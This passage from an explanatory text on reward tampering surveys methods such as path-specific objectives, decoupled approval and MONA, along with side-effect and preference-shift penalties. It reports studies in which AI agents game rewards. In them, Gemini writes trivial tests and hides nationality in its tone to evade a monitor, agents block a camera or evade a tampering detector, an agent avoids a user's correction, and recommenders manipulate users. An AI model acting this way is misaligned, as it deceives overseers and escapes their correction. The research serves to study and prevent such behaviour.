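### When the harm happens anyway

Suppose the organiser adds a question on a painful subject that matters to the group. The question is well worth asking, with a quality of 8, but heated enough to start the same quarrel.

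| Question | Quality | Ordinary score | Score with the quarrel held at none | Does a quarrel happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 7 | 7 | No |
| Baiting | 4 | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Heated but worthwhile | 8 | 13 | 8 | Yes |

The heated question wins under both scores, so the path-specific objective makes no difference, and the two members each lose 3 points of welfare. The quarrel is now a by-product, like the broken vase in the cleaning robot example. Because the quarrel adds 5 points in ordinary training, a question that starts it beats the careful question if its quality is above 2, while under the path-specific objective its quality must be above 7. The method therefore prevents the quarrel when the question's quality is between 2 and 7, but allows it when the quality is higher.

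Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that a system is unlikely to harm it without trying to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone only fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. The experiment in which X's ranked feed shifted some readers' policy views is a reason for caution about that suggestion.

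A system can also harm an unstable state regularly, not just by occasional accident. If the posts that a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a recommender that aims only to be interesting will radicalise them. In the discussion group, the risk of this kind of harm depends largely on whether the best questions tend to be the heated ones. Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that damages it, but they have no comparable way to prove that a state is stable.

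Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, in which showing readers an article makes them more interested in its topic. They treated readers' interests, but not their loyalty to the service, as delicate, because they considered it fair to win loyalty by giving good recommendations. As in the original experiment, the best recommenders in a population regularly replaced the worst. The new method changed only how the recommenders were scored, calculating the score as if they had not influenced readers' interests.

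Over 100 runs, this slowed but did not stop the drift in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even a recommender that picked topics at random changed readers' interests a little, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed each reader the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moved recommenders between copies of the environment, reduced the drift at first but led to more of it later, apparently because it made the recommenders more accurate.

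### Estimating a score that nobody gave

The calculation is easy in simulations because the researchers write the rules, but the organiser has only real ratings. When a baiting question starts a quarrel, the onlookers give the evening a 9, and the organiser never sees the 4 they would have given it without the quarrel.

For a single evening, the organiser could experiment by asking baiting questions when the two members who quarrel are away. The average rating could then serve as an estimate, provided their absence changes nothing else.

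Even a perfect experiment is not enough over several evenings, because tonight's question affects who turns up tomorrow. Tomorrow's audience affects the rating both directly and by influencing whether another quarrel breaks out. The calculation must use the audience that the baiting question attracted for the direct effect, but the audience that the careful question would have attracted for the quarrel. No real evening can have both audiences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say that experiments cannot identify such effects without further assumptions, although designers can calculate them in a simulation.

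They suggest three ways to approximate how the delicate state would change if undisturbed. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designers trust. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule for how the state usually changes by itself, or freeze it at its current value. Even an inaccurate approximation removes the incentive, provided that it does not depend on what the system does.

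In practice, an organiser might instead subtract a guessed number of points from the real ratings, and the result would then depend heavily on how accurate the guess was. If she took off 2 points for a quarrel that had added 5, the baiting question would score 7 and tie with the careful one, and any livelier quarrel would put the baiting question ahead. Designers also have to get the causal diagram right, decide which states count as delicate, which is a moral choice, and observe those states, which is hard when they are people's beliefs.

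### Learning a score that the system cannot steer

A system that learns what people want while already acting on it may be able to raise its score by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points, compared with 1 for medicine.

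| What the child knows about the parents | What choosing a parent does | Name for the process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Leaves the odds even, but can change the answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, but the child does not know on which career | Only reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |

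A learning process is unriggable if the average goal that the system expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. It is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, which the system can discover but not change. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where R is a possible reward function, h is everything the system has seen and done, and the sum covers every possible world μ. The system's actions can affect P(μ | h), its evidence about which world it is in. They cannot affect P(R | μ), which settles what is right in each world.

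A reward-learning process can be unriggable and still give an agent a reason to influence it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns a point if the other side wins. The odds that it will be rewarded for a White win are fifty-fifty with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the program should always swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

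Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened without the system's influence. An agent that must maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead to maximise the reward that people would have written had they never switched it on. The researchers tested this in a small grid where an agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. They defined the right career as whatever the mother would say. When both parents would have said doctor, an ordinary learner avoided asking, because until it asked, it gave the money an even chance of being right. It took the money and expected 4.9 points, but its true score was −0.1. The learner with the counterfactual goal went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

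In the discussion group, this method would stop the program from gaining by giving the onlookers a taste for quarrels. The organiser could judge each question by the standards the onlookers would have had after a month of careful questions. But in the original example, the onlookers enjoy a quarrel from the start, so they would still give the baiting question a 9 after that month, and the program would still ask it. Using what people would have become on their own as the standard can also go wrong in other ways. A similar objective pushed Derek into a life as a miserable poet.

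Everitt and Hutter's group analyse two other designs. In the simpler one, the agent judges all its future plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by planning to rewrite that function. Whether it accepts a correction from the user depends on how it treats its own later actions. In the group's example, the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds. An agent that foresees a correction changing its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if it will keep its current goal has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

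In direct learning, the agent treats everything the user says as evidence about what the user intended. The designers have to specify in advance how the user's words relate to the user's wishes, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A counterfactual learner can make a similar mistake by ignoring a correction that the user would not have made if the system had behaved differently. Both kinds of learner also have an incentive to find out more about what the user wants. This is usually good, but it could lead them to interrogate the user by force.

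The main drawback of an uninfluenceable learning process is its lack of flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers have to settle many details beforehand, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

### Rating one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action a system takes from the action people judge. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy, takes one, and asks a person how good the other would be. Training uses only the person's answer. That answer is supposed to reflect all the consequences of the judged action, including later ones, so the system maximises approval one step at a time.

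Suppose the discussion program can open a weak question (quality 4) with a compliment that cheers up the onlookers for the whole evening, so that they add 5 points to anything they rate. Under decoupled approval, the program asks the group one question and has the onlookers rate another, drawn separately.

| What happened that evening | Rating of the careful question | Rating of the weak question |
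|---|---|---|
| The program asked the careful question | 7 | 4 |
| The program asked the weak question with its compliment | 12 | 9 |

An ordinary program receives ratings only for what it did, 7 for the careful question and 9 for the weak one, so it learns to ask the weak one. If the decoupled program draws each question half the time, the careful question averages 9.5 and the weak one 6.5. The gap of 3 is the true difference in quality. The good mood still inflates the ratings, but by the same amount for both questions, so it favours neither.

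Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering can only change the answer to a query about action k in state s from the true approval, δ(s, k), to δ(s, k) + c, where c can depend on what the system did but not on k. Under this assumption, they prove that the average update to the policy is the same as it would be without tampering.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

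| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector did worst because the agent learned to get past it by moving each block a little at a time. Approval with a one-step horizon removed most of the tampering even without decoupling. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with no reason to tamper, which presumably disturbed the blocks only by accident.

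These results come from two runs per agent, and a program trained on the true rewards supplied the approval. People would find giving approval harder, because they would have to judge actions without ever seeing the results. They would also have to do it very often, since each agent took about 100 million steps.

The assumption about tampering is also strong. It fails for actions called self-aggrandising, which raise the rating only when they are themselves being rated. In the discussion group, the onlookers' amusement at tonight's quarrel would raise their rating of whichever question they judge, so the program could not gain from it. But if they judge the baiting question by imagining the quarrel and looking forward to it, that question regains its 5 points.

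### A short horizon with somebody else's foresight

A program that counts only tonight's rating has no reason to cultivate a taste for quarrels, but it also has no reason to care if a quarrel spoils tomorrow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon and get the foresight from an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the system chooses the action that maximises

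r_now + r_approval,

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the rewards the system actually receives at all later steps.

The careful question now wins in both of the earlier examples with several evenings. In one, the baiting question scores 9 but lowers the next evening's score by 5. The organiser foresees the loss and gives an approval of −5, so the baiting question totals 4 against the careful question's 7. In the other, the baiting question scores only 4 but gives the onlookers a taste for quarrels. The organiser sees no benefit in that taste and gives an approval of 0, so the total stays at 4.

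The approval has to be a prediction. If the organiser waited for the later ratings and used them as the approval, the program would again be rewarded for the taste it had created.

Farquhar and Varma's group used causal diagrams to show which incentives remain under MONA. The agent has a control incentive over the present state, its immediate reward and the approval, but not over later states or rewards. It can therefore gain by making the overseer think well of its current action, but not by setting up a trick that raises later rewards.

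The group tested MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's language model. In the programming task, the model first wrote test cases, which earned points for being correct, and then wrote code, which earned points for passing those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that even bad code could pass. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, the model earned less reward in training and wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the prompt had told the model that it was a bad programmer, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much MONA would help in normal use.

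In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality through its tone, and the monitor rarely objected. The model described the debts of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year as very low relative to income, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had little money left over. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

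The third test was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. A one-step agent with a good overseer behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. But when the overseer's foresight was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably.

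The group also tried basing approval on evidence instead of prediction. In the loan task, they gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used the outcome as approval. The trick came back, because the model learned to slant the text so that the fixed copy would make the rewarded decision. The model no longer coordinated with its future self, but it could still influence another decision-maker. Asking a group of forecasters might fail in the same way. If they noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly predict a good score and recommend the rewrite without telling the overseer why.

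MONA therefore depends on an overseer who predicts well without seeing the results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with one that had learned from examples. The original results that Heath worked from showed 91.5% reward hacking under ordinary training and none under MONA, where the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With the best learned overseer, there was still no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this result to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original. With so little training, the agent also had little chance to learn to game its overseer.

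Even a good overseer limits what the system can learn. Farquhar and Varma's group give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to expert players but was brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned it under MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. In 2025, the group advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch. They intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

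### What a compliment still earns

None of these methods reliably prevents a system from flattering the person about to judge it. Suppose a compliment adds 5 points to the rating of the question that contains it and has no other effect.

| Method | What the compliment earns |
|---|---|
| Path-specific objective with only the quarrel held fixed | 5 points |
| Path-specific objective with the onlookers' mood held fixed | Nothing, if the designers can estimate the rating without it |
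| Uninfluenceable reward learning | 5 points, if the onlookers would have liked compliments anyway |
| Decoupled approval | 5 points; nothing if it had raised every rating equally |
| MONA | 5 points |

Only a path-specific objective can remove the incentive to flatter a rater within a single answer, and only if the designers have thought of that incentive and can work out what the rater would have said without the flattery. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that MONA cannot stop a chatbot from choosing replies that match a user's beliefs. They argue that gaming within a single step is often easier to detect than a plan spread over many, and that designers should choose steps small enough for people to judge accurately. But even a single answer can be too hard for a rater to judge. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators saw one argument at a time and still accepted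 about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) reports a test on language models that points the same way. A model learned to write single replies to existing conversations, so it had no later turn to plan for. Its reward-model score kept rising, while its results on a separate benchmark first improved and then declined. Training on whole conversations with simulated users produced similar curves and some of the same habits, such as asking several questions in one reply.

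## Charging the system for its effects on others

Even when a quarrel earns no points, the program still asks the heated question because of the question's quality, and the quarrel still hurts two members. Another family of methods takes points away from the system when its actions leave other people worse off.

### A reward that counts other people

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built a penalty for effects on others into reinforcement learning. They begin with an agent that finishes its task and leaves, and other people then use the same surroundings. A later paper by the group, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), gives the example of a robot cook in a shared student kitchen. The robot should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food.

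At every step before the last, the agent earns

α₁ · r₁,

where r₁ is its ordinary reward. At the step that ends the task, it earns

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves the world in. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone could expect from that state onwards. The agent does not know who will come next or what they will want, so the sum covers several possible value functions, each weighted by its probability P(V). The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The multipliers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ = 0 and its own reward if α₁ = 0.

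In one of the group's experiments, two agents in a grid modelled on Minecraft act at the same time, so the learning agent receives a share of the other's reward at every step instead of at the end. Both need to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the other agent loses 100 points if it never gets the key.

| Weight on the other agent | What the learning agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
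|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the agent 1 point and spares the other a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the other's points is enough to make the agent return it. Waiting loses the agent another 8 points and spares the other a loss of 8, so it requires a weight above 1 and leaves the combined total unchanged.

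Alamdari and colleagues also describe two variants. The worst-case variant replaces the average over value functions with their minimum, which guards against rare disasters. The other replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses points if others end up worse off but gains none if they end up better off.

The group compares them in a grid where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for several others. When scored on the average effect on the others, the agent puts the doll close to most of them. When scored on the worst case, it puts the doll where the longest walk to it is shorter. When it gets no credit for making others better off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

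Because the agent is charged when the task ends, it might put off finishing. The researchers proved that the best policy always finishes if the agent is penalized for every step, does not discount later rewards and can always finish. Their other experiments are as small as these, and the researchers assigned the numbers that represent the agents' welfare.

### What the quarrel costs

Suppose the program in the discussion group loses α score points for each point of welfare that the two members lose. The penalty for any question that starts their quarrel is then 6α points.

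| Question | Score with the charge | Loses to the careful question if | Score with the charge but without the quarrel's 5 points | Loses to the careful question if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | | 7 | |
| Baiting | 9 − 6α | α is above 1/3 | 4 − 6α | Always |
| Heated but worthwhile | 13 − 6α | α is above 1 | 8 − 6α | α is above 1/6 |

At α = 1, the members' welfare counts as much as the onlookers' ratings, and the heated question only ties with the careful one. To prevent the heated question with the charge alone, the organiser would have to give the two members more weight than the onlookers. Someone who regards the onlookers' amusement as a real benefit might accept the tie. But the organiser wanted good discussions, and the heated question adds 1 point of quality while causing 6 points of hurt.

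The α she needs also rises by 1/6 for each extra point of amusement. If a very funny quarrel added 11 points, the baiting question would win unless α were above 4/3. Once the calculation leaves out the amusement, it no longer matters how funny the quarrel is.

Leaving out the amusement also makes mistakes about the harm less serious. Without it, at α = 1, the heated question loses if the organiser estimates the members' combined loss at more than 1 point. With it, she would have to estimate the loss at more than 6 points, which is higher than the actual loss.

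The two kinds of method complement each other. A charge covers the hurt that comes with a good question, which a path-specific objective ignores, but a charge used alone has to outweigh everything the system gains by causing that hurt. Using both allows a small α, so the system can still do things whose benefits exceed the harm. For example, at α = 1 and without the amusement, a question of quality 15 that started the same quarrel would still win, by 9 to 7.

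### Penalties on change in general

The considerate reward requires an estimate of what other people value. Earlier researchers tried to do without one by charging for any unnecessary change to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

r − β · d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets the weight. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, but it need not break the vase on its way across the kitchen. With a moderate β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, while the few seconds saved do not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

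A simple choice of d asks whether the agent can get back to the baseline. This charges as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where R(x; s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. If the world had ten possible states and an action put two of them out of reach, d would be 0.2.

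*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) measured an agent's effects using a set of other goals instead of reachable states. It penalized the agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue those goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals made agents cautious in small grid worlds without making them useless, so the designers did not have to know which goals mattered.

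Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) introduced a later method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, partly to give the earlier penalties a firmer basis. It rewards the agent for staying able to do other tasks in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase.

All these methods depend on the baseline, and each obvious choice can lead an agent astray.

| Baseline | What the agent may do |
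|---|---|
| The state at the start | Take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Rescue a vase from the belt for a reward, then put it back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | Go out and leave the door open, so that the wind breaks a vase |

In the sushi case, moving the dish doesn't help the agent with its own task. The agent moves it because the customer eating the sushi would change the world from its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Under the definition in their 2020 paper, an interference incentive exists if, with the task reward set to zero, some behaviour would still earn more of the added reward than a default, such as doing nothing.

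Interference matters a good deal when the surroundings include people. Suppose two members of the discussion group decide to leave. Under a penalty measured against the starting state, their departure counts as damage, so the program would gain by making it hard for them to leave.

Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. In the 2020 experiments, an agent that valued future tasks took the dish in every episode without this baseline and never took it with the baseline. When the experiments used a learned approximation of the method, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

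But the vase on the belt would also have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. After the agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase, it keeps losing points while the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back on the belt.

Resetting the baseline at each step solves that problem but creates the one with the door. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, even if it shuts the door afterwards. The baseline then includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the door. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so spilling the passenger's coffee looks harmless by comparison.

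These penalties differ from the considerate reward mainly because they measure the agent's own options. If the two members of the group make up within a week, the program can reach every state it could reach before the quarrel, so a reachability penalty that ignores delay is zero despite the hurt. A penalty on changes in both directions might penalize the program when two strangers become friends. Impact penalties suit damage that nobody thought to list, while the considerate reward suits effects on people, provided that someone can predict how they will fare.

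*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers on language-model agents have mostly looked for side effects during testing rather than training. Penalties have received little attention, but Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind while an agent runs, raising its weight after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones.

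### Charging for changed preferences

A penalty can also cover a system's effects on the people who produce its score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a company should estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it.

The company fits a model to records of what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences from their record, then uses an assumed rule to predict their next choice from those preferences. The company can then run the new recommender on the model and see how the simulated users change.

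Deciding which changes are bad is harder, so the researchers list a few that they consider fairly safe and penalise distance from those. One of these "safe shifts" is no change. Another is how users' preferences would drift if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The training objective is the sum of how much users engage with the items they choose, how much those items would have appealed to them under their initial preferences, and how much the items would have appealed to them under the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

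If the onlookers acquire a taste for quarrels, the baiting question scores 9 after the first evening but would still score 4 by their old standards. If random questions would not have given them that taste, the baiting question totals 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 under this objective, while the careful question totals 7 + 7 + 7 = 21.

Carroll and Dragan's group tested the method on simulated users whose preferences could change. The researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable, to give the recommender something to exploit.

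| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender won the most engagement by driving users towards one spot, where they chose items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, a larger drop than "slightly lower" in the paper's summary suggests, though engagement was still only 8% below that of an unpenalized recommender that looked one step ahead. The method is cautious by design, since it also penalizes good changes that nobody has specified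 as safe.

The estimate has to include how people change, or the charge may have no effect. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show this for a platform that never recommends harmful items but whose users sometimes ignore its suggestions and find such items elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, the chance of harm is k(1 − c), where c is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion and k is a constant. The platform maximises

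c − λk(1 − c) = (1 + λk)c − λk.

This is highest when c is highest, whatever the penalty λ. The platform would recommend exactly what it would have recommended without the penalty.

When people's tastes shift towards whatever they consume, the best recommendations change. Chee and colleagues simulated this with tastes estimated from real film ratings, counting a film as harmful if its parental guide rated any category "severe". For science fiction, simulated viewers accepted 81.2% of suggestions from a recommender that allowed for changing tastes, with a 3.7% chance of harm. For a recommender that assumed fixed tastes, the figures were 74.9% and 5.4%. The researchers assumed a rule for how tastes change, so the results do not show how much real viewers would benefit.

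### Whose welfare counts

Someone has to decide whom to include in the sum and how much weight to give each of them. Alamdari and colleagues give an example with an AI agent and two people, Alice and Bob. The agent and Bob want to reach an exit, and the shortest way runs through Alice's garden. Whoever is walking loses 1 point per step, and Alice loses 20 if someone tramples her flowers. The agent gives Bob the same weight as itself. If it gives Alice no weight, it walks through the garden. If it gives her a weight of 1, it goes around. If it gives her a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, since each trampling would count as 200. Bob then has to take the long way too.

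The system is not penalised for harming anyone left out of the sum. If the organiser counts only long-standing members, a question that baits two newcomers scores 9 again, however large α is. *GTAlign* (2025) trains language models on a combination of the user's welfare and the model's, which leaves out the welfare of an absent flatmate or colleague.

Models may also already weigh effects on others in ways that nobody chose. *HarvestBench* (2026) measured how much language models would give up to avoid running over animals, and every model it tested ran over wild animals more often than farm animals.

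A designer can also limit the system's effects on others instead of penalizing them. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes the principles for Anthropic's Claude models, which compare the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but keeps to the safety codes that protect others. A client cannot buy an exception to a safety code, but under a penalty with any finite weight α, a sufficiently popular quarrel still earns more reward than it loses. Limits are rigid, though, and a robot that must never do anything irreversible could not break an egg to cook it.

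### Who estimates the harm

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has a reasonable set of value functions for other people, and they leave open how to obtain one. They also point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. The two members who quarrel could report their own losses, but feedback can be expensive, biased and delayed, according to a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. The survey adds that the task and the side effects may not be measured in the same unit.

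The survey describes a method that needs no exchange rate between the main score and harm. The designer sets how much of the main score the system may give up, and the system causes as little harm as it can within that allowance. In the discussion group, an allowance of 2 points lets the system replace the baiting question (9) with the careful one (7). Replacing the heated question (13) takes 6 points, or only 1 if the calculation leaves out the amusement. The organiser still has to know which question hurts people more, but doesn't need to know by how much.

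Charges work best where harm is easy to detect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied coding agents that did each other favours without the required review and sometimes broke an absent team's software. A penalty for that harm reduced the share of tasks involving favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. Harmful favours halved, and harmless ones became more common. Automated tests could detect this harm by checking whether the other team's software still worked, but no such test exists for harm to a friendship.

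### The estimate as a new target

The charge adds an arrow from harm to the score, so the program now has a control incentive over the harm, or over whatever record of it the organiser keeps. It can raise its score by hurting people less, but also by targeting people who do not complain or by persuading those it has hurt to report a good experience.

Giving no credit for improvement prevents one of these kinds of gaming. The plain considerate reward rises with other people's welfare, so a program could increase its reward without limit by coaxing them into glowing reports. With the cap, it gains nothing from raising reports above their starting level.

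People can exploit the charge as well. A member who reports great distress whenever politics comes up can keep politics out of the group. If the organiser discounts such reports, she may also discount sincere ones.

Carroll and Dragan's group measured how inaccurate an estimated penalty can be. They trained a long-horizon recommender on the learned model of users, without the penalty, and then scored it on all three parts of the objective. The model estimated a total of 7.17, but the actual total with the simulated users was 3.36. For a recommender trained with the penalty, the estimate was 15.15 and the actual total was 15.52. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, and the penalised one showed no sign of having exploited the model's errors. But the model greatly overestimated the score of the recommender that shifted users most, which is the one a company would most need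 to catch.

### Criticism and competition

A charge for hurt applies to useful remarks as well as cruel ones. Suppose a member plans to sell home-made preserves, and a question leads the others to explain why her recipe is unsafe. The discussion has quality 9, nobody finds it especially funny, and the member loses 3 points of welfare that evening. The question scores 9 − 3α, so the program chooses the careful question instead if α is above 2/3. If the organiser relies on the charge alone, she needs an α above 1 to stop the heated question, which also stops the useful criticism. If she also leaves the quarrel's amusement out of the score, any α between 1/6 and 2/3 stops the heated question and keeps the criticism.

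In principle, the considerate reward handles this case without such fine tuning, because a value function covers a person's future as well as tonight. If the warning leaves the member better off, the system isn't penalised. In practice, the organiser sees the hurt at once but may never know that the warning prevented an illness, so real estimates will tend to be biased against criticism.

Penalizing a system for its effects on the wrong people makes reward gaming worse. For example, penalizing a chatbot for hurting the user's feelings, but not for its effects on the absent person in a conflict, would push it back towards flattery. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) similarly warns that rewarding agreement alone may train conformity.

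Competition raises the same difficulty. If the program asks better questions, onlookers leave a rival group and its organiser is worse off. Charging the program for that loss would discourage the improvement, even though the onlookers benefit from it. Ignoring rivals would permit lies and threats against them. Counting rivals but not customers would be worse still, because it would reward price-fixing, which benefits every seller in the cartel at customers' expense. Competition law generally lets a firm take customers by offering something better but not by deceit. A designer following that rule would have to charge the system for losses it causes a rival through deceit but not for losses caused by a better product. A single weight on the rival's welfare cannot make that distinction.

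## Changing who judges, when and on what information

A fixed weight on a rival's losses treats losses caused by a lie the same as losses caused by a better product, but a person who knows what happened can usually tell the difference. Designers can therefore keep the scoring formula and try to collect better judgements by asking people later, telling them more before they answer, or asking someone else.

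### What people want on reflection

Clicks record people's first reactions, which often differ from what they want after thinking about it. In *Optimizing the news feed*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposed ranking posts by what users want after reflection. A platform would survey users in detail about what they want in their feeds and use machine learning to find the ranking that best satisfies each user's answers.

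Readers who discussed the proposal doubted it for several reasons. One, who had worked at Facebook, asked how optimisation changes the user. A feed that maximises scrolling changes what its users find important, so their considered answers may come to reflect the feed, as Bob's would after he saw the conspiracy content.

Another reader doubted that companies would try. Facebook already had a panel of users who judged the quality of their feeds, but it also checked each change against engagement, time on the site and advertising revenue. The reader expected the company to follow users' wishes only as far as revenue allowed, and thought that serving each person's preferences would open it to accusations of creating filter bubbles.

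Christiano replied that such companies care about their public image, that their owners and engineers care about more than profit, and that the change would cost little in advertising. He put the chance above 50% that within five years a Google or Facebook service would survey users in detail about content and explicitly optimise for their answers.

### Surveys inside the ranking

Companies moved in this direction. According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics*, YouTube began using measures of user satisfaction around 2015, and Facebook added measures of well-being to its feed in 2017. But Facebook's next big change, in January 2018, gave comments a lot of weight.

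Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more direct attempt in the company's short-video feed. Every day, Meta asks a random sample of users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Few users answer, so Meta trains a small model to predict the ratings from the main ranking model's existing forecasts. Videos with a high predicted rating get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

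When Facebook's older rules of thumb identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. So a company can sometimes serve its users better without losing engagement. But the test's survey ratings came from the same kind of question that trained the model, so they can't be used to detect what that question misses. Users are also asked how interesting a video was moments after watching it, when they may still be angry and rate a quarrel as very interesting.

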